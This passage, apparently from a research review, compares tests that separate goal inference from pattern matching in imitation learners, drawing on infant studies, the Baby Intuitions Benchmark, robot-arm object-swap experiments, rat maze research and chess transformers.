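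A small group of trials accounted for most of the difference. In these trials, the agent went around a wall even though a gap in it offered a shorter route to B. The agent's latest moves then fitted A and B equally well, but people rated A nearly twice as likely, since an agent heading for B would have gone through the gap. The rule gave A and B about equal ratings because it ignores the earlier path.

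The gap widened when people had to predict behaviour from a new starting point. In that experiment, 23 people watched an agent travel to its goal, sometimes by way of an apparent intermediate stop, and judged which of two paths it would take from elsewhere. A planning model that allowed for such stops reached a correlation of 0.96 with their judgements. The rule, which Baker and colleagues had to extend before it could make such predictions, reached 0.54.

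Real movements show the same pattern less sharply. Qian, Kryven and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling human intention inference in continuous 3D domains by inverse planning*, recorded actors reaching for one of 18 objects on a table and had observers guess the target partway through each reach. Early in the reach, a model that planned with a simulated body predicted the guesses slightly better than simpler rules, such as choosing the object nearest the hand. The simpler rules predicted the guesses increasingly well as the reach progressed, so a test that covers only the last stretch of a movement would have trouble distinguishing them from the planning model.

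A more recent paper, *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026), extends the comparison to tasks that involve hands and physical objects. The experiment gave 60 participants 36 trials with arrangements of five coloured blocks. In the goal trials, participants saw someone begin to rearrange the blocks and judged which of two final arrangements the person intended. In the action trials, they saw the starting and final arrangements and judged which of two first actions the person had taken. They answered on a slider, which measured how strongly they preferred each option.

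The researchers' model, GenEA, plans at several levels, choosing actions such as picking up a block, working out the arm movements with some imprecision, and simulating the effects of gravity. It can therefore find plans in which removing one block lets others drop into place. It assigns higher probability to plans that use less kinetic energy. Across both kinds of trial, its preferences correlated with people's at 0.88, significantly better than any alternative the researchers tested, including a version of the planner without the physics and OpenAI's GPT-5.

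The rules of thumb also did worse. In the goal trials, the rule chose the final arrangement that left the blocks the least distance to move. In the action trials, it chose the first action that left the fewest blocks to move. Both rules measure progress towards an arrangement without representing the person's body or the sequence of actions needed.

None of this shows that a trained imitator infers goals. Shah and colleagues compared models by their fit to human judgements, and their best model is a hand-built planner with a physics simulator, not a network trained on demonstrations. They present GenEA as an account of the problem people solve, without claiming that the mind follows the same steps. GPT-5's weaker result does not show that networks cannot infer goals, because the researchers prompted it without training it on the task and scored it by how closely it matched people. The rules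 that fit human judgements less well than GenEA also differ from the four pattern-matching policies proposed for robots.

### What each account predicts

The table compares the inverse-planning account with the four versions of the pattern-matching account: replay, scene-keyed behaviour, selection with tracking, and a rule of thumb (here, going to the nearest object). The comparison assumes that the demonstrations were varied enough to identify the goal. For cases where the required action changes but the scene does not, it also assumes that the learner receives evidence of the change, such as a new instruction or a different first move by the agent it is watching.

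*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) gives more exact predictions for what a robot should do when the scene stays the same but the instruction changes. A policy that follows the scene should go to where the original task happened. One that uses the instruction to recall a location should go to where the requested object stood in training. One that uses the image to find the object should go to where the object is now. A tester can distinguish these policies only if the three places differ.

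| Test | Replay | Scene-keyed behaviour | Selection with tracking | Rule of thumb (nearest object) | Inverse planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal object moved | Goes to the old place | Goes to the old place | Follows a small shift; after a large one, goes to the old place | Follows it unless another object is nearer | Follows it wherever it can be reached |
| Layout changed by an obstacle or a new start | Makes the same moves and is blocked or misses | Makes the same moves, or switches routine if the change resembles another scene | Takes the familiar route and corrects only near the end | Finds a route, but a new start may make the wrong object nearest | Finds a new route to the same goal |
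| Scene unchanged, different action now best | Repeats the old action | Repeats the old action | Carries out whichever familiar routine the new instruction calls up, whether or not it fits | Repeats the old action, since the nearest object is the same | Takes the newly required action |
| Form of the errors | The same moves every time | A complete routine from the wrong task | A well-aimed movement to the wrong object or place | Consistent choice of the nearest object | Pursuit of another goal that also fits the evidence, or a poor route to the right one |
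| More varied demonstrations | One list of moves no longer fits, so the loss stays high | Improves in scenes like the added ones | Improves between and near the added cases | Fits worse once the nearest object is often not the goal | Improves in new combinations of goal and layout too |

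## Tests that move or swap the goal

The most direct way to test whether an imitator pursues a goal is to move the goal and see whether the imitator's behaviour changes to match. Psychologists ran a version of this test on infants, swapping the positions of two objects, long before engineers ran it on robot policies.

### Two toys that trade places

In *Infants selectively encode the goal object of an actor's reach* (1998), the psychologist Amanda Woodward showed infants of five and nine months a hand that repeatedly reached for one of two toys. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) describes the hand reaching left for a ball rather than right for a bear. The toys then changed places, and the hand reached either right for the ball, a new movement towards the same toy, or left for the bear, the same movement towards a new toy.

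Infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them, so psychologists use looking time to measure surprise. In Woodward's study, infants watched a hand repeatedly reach left for a toy. After that toy switched places with a bear, the infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the original toy, even though the reach to the left repeated the movement they had been watching.

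Before the swap, "the hand goes for the ball" and "the hand goes left" both predicted a reach to the left. After it, the first predicted a reach to the right. The swap also guards against the simpler explanation that infants were comparing only movements. Infants look longer at anything new, so an infant doing that would have looked longer at the reach for the ball, because it now went in a new direction.

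Swapping two objects has an advantage over moving one object to an empty spot, because the same places stay occupied and only the objects in them change. But infants' surprise when the hand takes the bear instead of the ball does not show that they reason about plans, because an infant who had merely learned that the hand goes with the ball would also be surprised.

### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

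Gandhi and colleagues turned this experiment, and several others on infants, into a benchmark for machines. Its short animations are seen from above and show a simple shape, the agent, moving around a grid that contains other shapes. Each episode begins with eight familiarization trials, which show how the agent behaves. The test trial that follows has two possible outcomes, only one of which fits the agent's earlier behaviour.

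The model under test is shown a video and predicts the agent's next move, or the next frame, at every step, without ever controlling the agent. Its surprise at a video is defined as its largest prediction error at any step. The model gets a pair of videos right if its surprise is lower for the video whose outcome fits the agent's goal. Guessing would get 50% of pairs right on average.

The preference task adapts Woodward's swap. During familiarization, the agent always starts in the same place and goes to the same one of two objects, and each object stays in roughly the same part of the grid. In the test trial, the two objects trade places. In the expected outcome, the agent takes a new path to the object it went to before. In the unexpected outcome, it takes the old path to the other object.

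Because the two outcomes are so different, the score can help identify what a model has learned. The table gives the scores of four idealized observers.

| What the observer predicts | Outcome that surprises it less | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent goes to its usual object | New path, same object | 100% |
| The agent goes to its usual place | Old path, other object | 0% |
| The agent goes to the nearer object | Whichever path is shorter | 50%, if the usual object is nearer in half the episodes |
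| Nothing in particular | Either, at random | 50% |

A score well below 50% is a sign that the model has learned the place. A score near 50% can come from guessing or from a consistent rule of thumb, so the tester has to look at the individual predictions to tell which.

The researchers trained the models on 80% of the benchmark's 28,000 background episodes, which included only expected outcomes. In 10,000 episodes, the agent crosses the grid to a single object. In another 10,000, two objects lie close to the agent in varied positions, and it always approaches the same one. The remaining episodes introduce a second agent or a barrier that the agent must unlock. The preference task requires knowledge of both crossing the grid and preferences. A model could learn about each from these episodes, but it never saw an agent cross the grid to the object it preferred.

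One behaviour-cloning model used a simple network that processed each moment of the familiarization trials separately. It scored 26.3%, meaning that it assigned less surprise to the agent's return to the old location in almost three quarters of the pairs. The researchers concluded that it had learned a preferred location instead of a preferred object, which they found surprising because the objects' positions varied in the background episodes. Within the eight familiarization trials, however, location and object went together, so those trials alone are consistent with either preference.

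A second behaviour-cloning model used a recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next. It scored 48.3%, and a recurrent model that predicted video frames scored 47.6%. In about 70% of trials, these models predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object, whichever one it had gone to before, so they were not guessing. The results match different versions of the pattern-matching account. The simple network behaved as if it had stored a place, and the recurrent models followed a rule of thumb.

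Gandhi and colleagues point out that the recurrent models may also have failed because the test trials were longer than the preference episodes in training, which were short because the objects lay next to the agent. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, add that the recurrent behaviour-cloning model did about ten times worse than the simple one on that training task. It may never have learned much about preferences, in which case its test score is weak evidence of how it would apply them in a new scene.

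The same researchers gave the task to 11-month-old infants over video calls. In a first experiment with 24 infants and a second with 48, the infants looked longer when the agent went to the other object. The effect was modest, with p-values of 0.040 and 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The second experiment found no reliable difference in looking time on four of the benchmark's six tasks, so infants provide a clear standard for the object swap but not for the whole benchmark.

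### What later models score

The 2021 scores come from small networks trained only on the benchmark's animations, and later models have done better on parts of the benchmark. The table includes the multi-agent task, which tests whether a model links a preference to the agent that showed it. A model passes if its surprise is higher when the familiar agent goes to the object it previously did not choose than when a new agent does.

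| Model | Preference task | Multi-agent task |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, simple network | 26.3% | 48.7% |
| Behaviour cloning, recurrent network | 48.3% | 48.2% |
| Video prediction, recurrent network | 47.6% | 50.3% |
| Video transformer | 80.8% | 49.2% |
| IRENE | 48.5% | 74.9% |
| Bayesian inverse planning | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Hein and Diepold, in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, trained the video transformer on the same background episodes as the recurrent networks. It usually predicted that the agent would follow its object to the new place, which counts against the idea that the training data lead every network to learn the place or the nearer object. But the transformer scored at chance on the multi-agent task, so it may have learned only that a certain object attracts whatever agent is present, not what a particular agent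 wants.

*Neural Reasoning About Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2023) presents IRENE, which combines a network that represents each scene as a set of linked objects with a transformer that summarizes the familiarization trials. IRENE did much better than the earlier models at tying preferences to agents, but it scored no better than chance on the preference task. Trouble perceiving the scenes cannot explain this, because IRENE received a list of every object's type, position, colour and shape. Its score on the preference task also hardly changed when Bortoletto and colleagues retrained it on every combination of the four kinds of background episode.

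A difference between the two tasks may help explain the result. During familiarization for the multi-agent task, the objects appear in widely varying places, so the agent's choices show that it is pursuing a particular object rather than a place. In the preference task, its choices fit either goal equally well.

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) reports the almost perfect scores. Its program is an inverse planner, not an imitation learner. It represents an agent's preference as a set of unknown probabilities, one for each object, and updates them after every trial. The probability of a goal in the test trial therefore depends on which objects the agent chose earlier, not on where those objects stood.

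A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose the observer starts with no opinion about whether an agent prefers the ball or the bear, so that every probability of choosing the ball is equally likely. After eight trips to the ball, the predicted chance of a ninth is

$$P_0(\text{ball}) = \frac{1 + 8}{2 + 8} = 0.9$$

One of the program's measures of surprise is how far its belief about the goal shifts as the agent moves,

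$$\max_t \; \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_g \left| P_t(g) - P_0(g) \right|$$

where $P_t(g)$ is the probability of goal $g$ at step $t$ of the test trial. If the agent heads steadily for the ball, the probability of the ball rises from 0.9 to nearly 1, and the surprise is about 0.1. If it heads for the bear, the probability of the bear rises from 0.1 to nearly 1, and the surprise is about 0.9. Swapping the objects does not affect this comparison.

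The program had several advantages over the networks. It read the positions of everything in the scene directly, and its designers used synthetic episodes to tune the formula that turns surprise into a plausibility rating. Bortoletto and colleagues left it out of their own comparison for reasons like these. It also considered only objects as possible goals, so a change of place could not mislead it. Its score is best used as a check that the eight trials contain enough information to find the answer, at least for an observer who already assumes that agents want objects. Lack of information therefore does not explain a network's failure.

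### Failing competently

A learner that misses the moved goal may no longer be able to navigate, or it may be heading efficiently for something else. This distinction is central to the tests in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), which used agents that learned from reward instead of demonstrations.

Researchers trained one agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles. An agent trained in a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner still went to that corner after they moved the cheese. An agent that fell into the first pit in CoinRun would have scored just as badly, but the researchers could not have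 inferred its goal from that failure.

The agents' reward did not help, because in training it was always in the same place. Gandhi and colleagues saw something similar on their benchmark, where a model trained with a reward for approaching the goal did about as well as behaviour cloning. In tests of imitators, both a competent run to the wrong place and a helpless run count as failures in a success rate, so the tester also has to record where the learner went.

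### Moving the target of a robot arm

Robot policies have a simpler problem than models that watch agents, because the instruction states the goal, but they also have to reach it themselves. Zhou and colleagues moved the target objects in LIBERO tasks by increasing distances. The success rates of $\pi_0$ and OpenVLA, an older vision-language-action model, fell to zero once the displacement passed 0.2 units. $\pi_{0.5}$ had some success up to about 0.4 units, then also fell to zero.

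Zhou and colleagues report that even small offsets led the arm towards the place where the object had stood in the demonstrations. The arm moved competently but to the old location, which suggests that the policy had stored that location. A drop in success alone could mean only that the arm cannot grasp objects in unfamiliar places. Zhou and colleagues conclude from such cases that the policies do not locate objects at all, but their curves do not support so strong a claim. $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded at moderate displacements, which it could not have done without some information about where the object was.

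They also replaced the target with a different object. Given the instruction to pick up the salad dressing and put it in the basket, the arm reached for a can of alphabet soup that stood in the dressing's place. This test is weaker evidence than a swap, in which the named object is still there to be picked up. With no salad dressing in the scene, the policy had no correct action, and no demonstration had shown it what to do when the target was missing.

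Chen and colleagues ran the swap test on two policies and all four suites, using the part of LIBERO-PRO that exchanges the positions of objects or destinations and leaves the instruction alone. The table shows success rates over 500 runs each for familiar scenes, scenes in which an object has a new appearance (a nuisance change), and swapped scenes (a counterfactual change).

| Suite | $\pi_{0.5}$, familiar | $\pi_{0.5}$, new appearance | $\pi_{0.5}$, swapped | GR00T-N1.7, familiar | GR00T-N1.7, new appearance | GR00T-N1.7, swapped |
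|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.4% | 98.0% | 46.6% | 93.6% | 93.0% | 1.2% |
| Object | 98.6% | 94.4% | 18.2% | 95.6% | 86.0% | 0.0% |
| Goal | 96.4% | 88.8% | 34.2% | 94.2% | 76.0% | 2.2% |
| Long | 91.8% | 66.8% | 9.4% | 89.0% | 54.6% | 0.2% |

GR00T-N1.7 and $\pi_{0.5}$ both did worse after a swap than after a change of appearance in every suite. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in only 18 of its 2,000 swapped runs, while $\pi_{0.5}$ averaged 27.1%. On the Goal suite, the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ was close to the 38% that Zhou and colleagues measured for it under position changes, a condition in which OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ never succeeded.

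The gap between the two policies in the table may come partly from their training. The $\pi_{0.5}$ model learned all four suites together, while Chen and colleagues used a separate GR00T-N1.7 model for each suite. A model trained on all four may have seen a wider range of positions.

Distance alone does not explain which swaps are hardest. For each swapped scene, Chen and colleagues found the closest demonstrated layout of the same task and averaged the distances between corresponding objects and fixtures. The median of these averages was 6.6 cm in the Spatial suite and 6.4 cm in the Object suite, yet $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded more than twice as often in the Spatial suite. The averages include objects that did not move, so the swapped objects may have moved much farther.

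Two policies trained on the same demonstrations can succeed almost equally often in familiar scenes but differ considerably in how often they follow the goal. Chen and colleagues trained another version of $\pi_{0.5}$ on the original demonstrations and kept its language component fixed, whereas training had adjusted every part of the official model. Averaged over three training runs, this version succeeded in 38.3% of the Object swaps, about twice the official model's rate, although both succeeded in over 97% of familiar scenes. The comparison is not controlled, since the two may differ in other training details.

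### Shifting, swapping, and doing both

The swap success rates do not show what the arm did when it failed, so Chen and colleagues watched recordings of $\pi_{0.5}$ on the Object suite under three changes, while keeping the instruction the same. An annotator compared each run with the original behaviour, the behaviour the changed scene required, and other demonstrated tasks.

When the researchers moved the target by 10 cm, the arm followed it in 25 of 30 runs. When they swapped the target with another object in the scene, the policy kept its original behaviour in 25 of 30 runs and went to the named object in three. Taken alone, the first result looks like pursuit of the goal, and the second looks like replay of a fixed movement.

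The combined probe resolves the conflict, because in all nine runs the arm adjusted to the shifted object and picked it up, although it was the wrong one. With only nine runs, the true rate of this behavior could plausibly be as low as about 70%, but that would still be far from what either replay or goal pursuit predicts.

| Learner | Target shifted 10 cm | Target exchanged with another object | Exchanged, and the other object shifted 10 cm |
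|---|---|---|---|
| Replay or scene-keyed behaviour | Reaches for the old spot and misses | Takes the wrong object | Reaches for the old spot and misses |
| Selection with tracking | Follows the target | Takes the wrong object | Follows the wrong object |
| Nearest object | Takes the target if it is still the nearest | Takes the wrong object if the old place is the nearest | Takes the wrong object if it is still the nearest |
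| Pursuit of the named object | Follows the target | Goes to the target's new place | Goes to the target's new place |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, as observed | Followed the target in 25 of 30 runs | Kept the original behaviour in 25 of 30 runs | Followed the wrong object in 9 of 9 runs |

The labels depend on human judgement, so Chen and colleagues had a second annotator label 117 of the 381 runs in their wider set, which covered all four suites. The two annotators agreed 90.6% of the time on whether the behaviour matched a familiar demonstration. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.78.

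For $\pi_{0.5}$, the shift results are evidence against replay and scene-keyed behaviour, and the exchange results are evidence that it was not pursuing the named object in most runs. Selection with tracking fits the results of all three probes. The result also reconciles Zhou and colleagues' observations with those of Chen and colleagues. If the simulator's unit is a metre, as is conventional, a 10 cm shift is well within the range where $\pi_{0.5}$ still succeeded.

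GR00T-N1.7 fits this description less well. It did what the changed scene required, or nearly so, in only 11 of the same 69 Object runs (15.9%). Thirty of the 69 were simple 10 cm shifts, so it can have followed at most 11 of those, compared with 25 for $\pi_{0.5}$. In the other 58 runs it carried out a familiar behaviour. Its near-zero rate on swapped scenes supports the same conclusion. It may track objects over a shorter distance than $\pi_{0.5}$, or it may depend more on a stored movement.

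$\pi_{0.5}$ could still be following the nearest-object rule. If the target's usual place was also the closest to the gripper, the rule would predict the same three results as selection with tracking. A tester could distinguish the two explanations by leaving the target where it was and putting another object nearer to the gripper. A policy that follows the rule should pick up the nearer object, while one that heads for the familiar place should ignore it. None of the three Object probes included a nearer object.

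Selection with tracking also does not explain all of the evidence. A policy that always took whatever stood in the old place would fail almost every swap, as GR00T-N1.7 does, but $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 18.2% of the Object swaps and 46.6% of the Spatial ones. So in some runs it reached the right object in its new place, but we cannot tell from the success rates whether it found the object by its name or reached it in some other way.

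## Tests that change the layout, the obstacles or the start

Moving the goal tests whether an imitator follows it. A complementary test keeps the goal in place and adds or removes an obstacle, rearranges the surroundings, or starts the imitator somewhere new. A learner that plans should find another route, while one that has stored a sequence of moves should repeat it even if the moves no longer make sense.

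The tester has to compare the imitator's moves as well as the outcomes, because replaying memorized moves can sometimes reach the goal. On the three-by-three grid, every demonstration starts in the bottom left and goes right, right, up, up to a cup in the top right. If the tester starts the imitator in the bottom right instead, a planner goes up twice. An imitator that replays the old moves bumps into the wall twice and then goes up twice, so it also reaches the cup. Replay reaches the top right from every square of this grid, because the outer walls stop it from overshooting. A new route to the same square also cannot show whether the imitator is heading for the cup or for the corner.

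### A learned turn or a learned place

In the 1940s, psychologists argued over a similar question about rats in mazes. Clark Hull held that a rat learns habits, each linking a stimulus to a response such as a right turn, while Edward Tolman held that it learns how the places around it are related and uses that knowledge to get to the food (Goodman, 2021, *Place vs. Response Learning*). The rats learned by finding food, not by watching demonstrations, but the experimenters had the same problem as testers of imitators, because rats with either kind of knowledge run a familiar maze in the same way.

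In 1946, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish compared how quickly two groups of rats learned to find food in a cross-shaped maze with four arms. Each rat started sometimes from one arm and sometimes from the opposite one. For one group the food stayed in the same place, so the rats had to turn left from one start and right from the other. For the other group the researchers moved the food so that the same turn always led to it. Whyte (2009), in *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning by Rats*, reports that every rat in the fixed-place group reached the target of ten errorless runs in a row, but only three of the eight rats in the fixed-turn group did so within 72 trials.

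A later design is closer to the tests that researchers now give to imitators. The experimenter always starts the rat in the same arm and puts the food in the same place, so the rat can reach the food either by repeating a turn or by going to that place. Then the experimenter releases the rat from the opposite arm, where the old turn and the old place lead to different arms. In 1996, Packard and McGaugh found that after 28 training trials more rats went to the old place than made the old turn, but after another 28 more rats made the turn. Chang and Gold tested rats every 20 trials and saw the same change. Five of six rats went to the place on the first test, and most made the turn on all the later ones.

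Goodman notes that rats tend to learn the place when the room has many landmarks and the turn when it has few. An animal may learn both, since *Place versus response learning revisited* found strong place and response learning in separate tests of the same well-trained rats. A test that puts the two in conflict shows which one controls the behaviour at that stage of training, but it does not show that the learner lacks the other.

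In 1949, Blodgett, McCutchan and Mathews objected that the original experiment had not separated going to a place from running in a direction. The rats that went to a fixed place also always ran in the same compass direction from the junction, for instance west. The table shows what three rats would do after learning to start in the south arm and turn left to food in the west arm.

| Test | Learned a left turn | Learned to go west | Learned the place |
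|---|---|---|---|
| Start in the south arm, as in training | West arm | West arm | West arm |
| Start in the north arm | East arm | West arm | West arm |
| Shift the maze west, so that its east arm is where the west arm was | West arm | West arm | East arm |

Blodgett and colleagues shifted the maze between two positions and found that rats that had to reach a fixed place made more errors than any other group. Skinner and colleagues confirmed this in 2003, but when they rotated the maze instead of shifting it, rats learned the place readily. They suggested that the views from the two shifted positions were so similar that the rats did not notice the move. A rat might therefore fail to reach the right place because it does not recognize that its start has changed.

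In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish blocked the path their rats had learned and opened several new ones. According to Kim (2022) in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, the rats could take a shortcut to the food. A memorized series of turns cannot produce a shortcut, but a rough sense of the food's direction might.

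### Removing an obstacle

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues repeatedly showed infants a small circle jumping over an obstacle to reach a large circle. They then removed the obstacle, and the small circle either jumped as before or went straight across. The infants were surprised by the jump, although they had seen it many times and had never seen the straight path.

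Infants seem to have expected a direct path only from an agent that had been taking the most efficient path available. When the small circle had jumped from the start with no obstacle in its way, they formed no expectation about what it would do later. This makes it unlikely that they simply expected things to move in straight lines, which would also have explained their reaction.

Infants can also infer the layout from the action. *12 month old infants represent probable endings of motion events* (2018) describes an experiment in which an object jumped while passing behind a screen, and infants inferred that the screen hid a barrier. This resembles inverse planning, except that the environment is unknown instead of the goal.

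None of this requires infants to think about desires. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), which draws on similar results with nine-month-olds, argues that infants first explain an action by the end it serves and only later by what the agent wants. An imitator could likewise relate actions to outcomes and obstacles without representing the demonstrator's mind.

### Barriers and keys in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark

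Gandhi and colleagues adapted the infant experiment for machines. In the eight familiarization trials of their efficiency task, an agent goes around a barrier to reach an object. The researchers then remove or move the barrier and show the model two videos. In one, the agent takes the efficient path. In the other, it repeats its earlier path, which is now needlessly long. To control for models that simply favour shorter videos, a second version starts the object closer to the agent in the inefficient video, so that both journeys take the same time.

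All three small networks that Gandhi and colleagues trained did well. The video-prediction network's surprise was lower for the efficient path than for the old one in 99.2% of pairs. A model that predicted the agent would repeat its earlier path would have scored close to zero. On the pairs matched for time, the two behaviour-cloning networks scored 99.1% and the video network scored 99.9%.

A model that expects every agent to take the shortest path to the object can pass these tests without learning anything from the eight familiarization trials. The next comparison checks for this. Both videos show an agent taking an inefficient path. In one, the agent had taken efficient curved paths around a barrier during familiarization, and in the other it had taken the same paths with no barrier in the way. A model that learned from the trials should be more surprised by the detour when the agent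 had been efficient before.

The instrumental-action task tests whether a model understands a detour as a means to an end. During familiarization, a green barrier separates the agent from an object. The agent fetches a key, puts it into a lock to remove the barrier, and goes to the object. In the test trials, the barrier may be absent, present but not in the way, or blocking the object. The agent should fetch the key only when the barrier blocks the object. The table gives the share of pairs of videos in which each model gave the correct video the lower surprise score. Guessing would get 50%.

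| Less surprising video, compared with more surprising one | Behaviour cloning, simple network | Behaviour cloning, recurrent network | Video prediction, recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour by a wasteful agent, compared with detour by an efficient one | 73.8% | 56.5% | 50.1% |
| No barrier: straight to the object, compared with to the key | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Barrier not in the way: straight to the object, compared with to the key | 55.2% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
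| To the key when the barrier blocks the object, compared with to the key when it does not | 47.1% | 56.8% | 62.9% |

The recurrent networks hardly distinguished between wasteful and efficient agents. They appear to have expected every agent to take short paths. The simple network did better, though Gandhi and colleagues describe even its expectation as weak. The failure may come partly from the training data. None of the four kinds of background episode includes an agent that takes needless detours, so the networks saw thousands of examples in which it was safe to assume efficiency. An ideal Bayesian observer with the same experience would also need strong evidence to give up that assumption, although eight wasteful trials in a row should be some evidence against it.

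Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the models handled the key task by predicting that the agent would go straight to the object. That rule predicts a perfect score when there is no barrier, and the networks came close. It also predicts a score near 50% in the last row, because both videos there show a trip to the key and the rule makes each equally surprising. It fits the third row less well. A model that strictly followed the rule would score 100% even with a harmless barrier present, but the networks scored between 55.2% and 78.2%. Seeing a green barrier seems to have made them sometimes predict a trip to the key, even when the barrier blocked nothing.

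The researchers point out that the barrier surrounded the agent in the background episodes but surrounded the object in the test. A network could have learned that an enclosed agent goes to the key, which would not help when the object is enclosed instead. A planner that understood barriers would not need to see both cases.

A third task, the inaccessible goal, tests layout and preference together. An agent repeatedly chooses one of two objects, then goes to the other one. The switch should be surprising if the preferred object is still within reach, but not if walls now surround it. The video network got 74.0% of these pairs right, though it often predicted that the agent would head for the walled-off object. It could plan a short path across open ground but was less reliable at detecting when no path existed.

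### Chess as imitation of a planner

Chess is a harder test of the same ability, because the goal never changes but the layout changes in every game. The demonstrator can also be a known planner, such as the chess program Stockfish, which chooses its moves by searching through possible continuations. A network that learns from those moves is imitating a search it does not perform.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took the positions from 10 million human games and had the chess engine Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They trained transformers to predict those estimates. To play, a network predicts the value of every legal move and plays the highest, without looking ahead. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached an Elo rating of 2,895 against human players on the website Lichess, which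 is grandmaster level. Elo ratings measure playing strength from results, and a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%. Nearly every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data, so the network cannot have been looking up stored positions.

To test for general skill, Ruoss and colleagues used Chess960, which has the same pieces, rules and goal as ordinary chess but randomly arranges the pieces behind the pawns, making memorized openings useless. Their smallest network, with 9 million parameters, had a rating of 2,054 in ordinary blitz games, played mostly against other programs, and 1,539 in Chess960. If the two ratings were on the same scale, a player with the lower rating would be expected to score only about 5% against one with the higher rating. The researchers conclude that the change was probably too great for their models, although they did not test the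 larger networks on Chess960.

Rote learning of openings does not easily explain the fall. The researchers had removed duplicate positions from the training data, so the network saw the standard starting position and the common openings only a handful of times. But almost every position it saw came from a game that began with the standard arrangement, and what it learned about where pieces belong may not have carried over to other starting arrangements.

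This network learned the value of every move instead of just the move that Stockfish chose, so it is not strictly a behaviour-cloning system. When Ruoss and colleagues trained small networks on the same number of examples, the behaviour-cloned one scored about 250 Elo points lower than those that predicted values. They suspect this is because its training data recorded only the best move and nothing about how good the others were.

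### Unusual positions and shuffled openings

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár used behaviour cloning to train a transformer with 270 million parameters on Stockfish's best move for each of about 528 million positions, from a dataset built by Ruoss and colleagues. They first removed the 0.43% of positions that can arise only when a player promotes a pawn, so that they could test the network on kinds of position it had certainly never seen. Examples are positions with three white queens or with two bishops of one side on squares of the same colour. They did not restrict the network to legal moves when it played.

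The table shows how often its move was legal, how often it matched the first choice of a newer version of Stockfish, and how often it was among that version's top three.

| Positions | Legal | Stockfish's first choice | Among its top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles of familiar kinds | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% |
| Other positions of familiar kinds | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
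| Positions with too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% |
| Positions with two bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
| Artificial boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

The high rates of legal moves show that what the network learned about how the pieces move carries over to strange boards. They are not evidence that it pursues checkmate, because a program that picked legal moves at random would score 100% in the first column. Evidence about the network's goals has to come from which legal moves it chooses.

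That evidence can be hard to interpret. All four of the network's errors on the puzzles with promoted pieces involved moving a pinned piece, one that must stay put because it shields its own king. In one of them, the network moved its queen to a square where it would have given checkmate if the move had not exposed the network's own king. A player trying to give checkmate might make that mistake, but so might a network that had learned to put queens next to enemy kings.

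On 100 familiar positions, the newer version of Stockfish agreed 63% of the time with the training labels, which an older version had produced under a shorter time limit. The network's 56.3% agreement on familiar positions is close to that rate. Unfamiliar pieces made little difference on puzzles, where any move but the right one is much worse. The network got the entire solution right for 54.7% of the puzzles with unfamiliar pieces, compared with 58.8% of the familiar ones. On the crowded artificial boards, it hardly ever found a good move, although most of its moves were legal.

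The results from the Chess960 starting positions are harder to interpret, because many first moves are reasonable. Of the network's moves, 88.8% were among Stockfish's top ten, but a starting position has at most 20 legal moves, and only 12 of them are moves that strong players often make. Someone who chose at random among those 12 could land in the top ten about five times in six. Agreement with Stockfish's first choice is more informative. Its most common first choice was to advance the queen's pawn two squares, which it did in 150 of the 959 positions. The network matched Stockfish's first choice 22.7% of the time, only moderately better than the 15.6% that a program would get by always making that move.

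The network came close to being such a program. In 695 of the 959 positions, it opened by advancing a pawn two squares, either d2–d4 or c2–c4. Stockfish, which adapts its choice to the arrangement, chose those moves in 267. Both moves are sound in ordinary chess and often in Chess960, so the network did not necessarily play badly, but its first moves depended much less on the layout than Stockfish's did.

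### Why two measures of Chess960 strength disagree

Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play complete games. In a tournament against Stockfish weakened to skill levels 0 to 4 (the maximum is 20), it did clearly worse at Chess960 than at ordinary chess. But on Lichess, its ratings for the two games were almost the same.

| | Ordinary chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Place among six players in the tournament | 3rd | 5th |
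| Share of points won in the tournament | 61% | 36% |
| Lichess rating | 1,550 ± 45 | 1,571 ± 51 |
| Share of Lichess players rated below it | 48.5% | 42.9% |
| Average rating of its Lichess opponents | 1,572 | 2,041 |
| Share of Lichess games against humans | 14% | 57% |

The researchers suggest that the opponents explain the difference. Stockfish searches for the best move whatever the starting arrangement, so the change doesn't weaken it. Human players rely on patterns and memorized openings, so Chess960 weakens them as well as the network. If they are right, the tournament measures how much the network's play worsens, and Lichess measures whether it worsens more than people's does.

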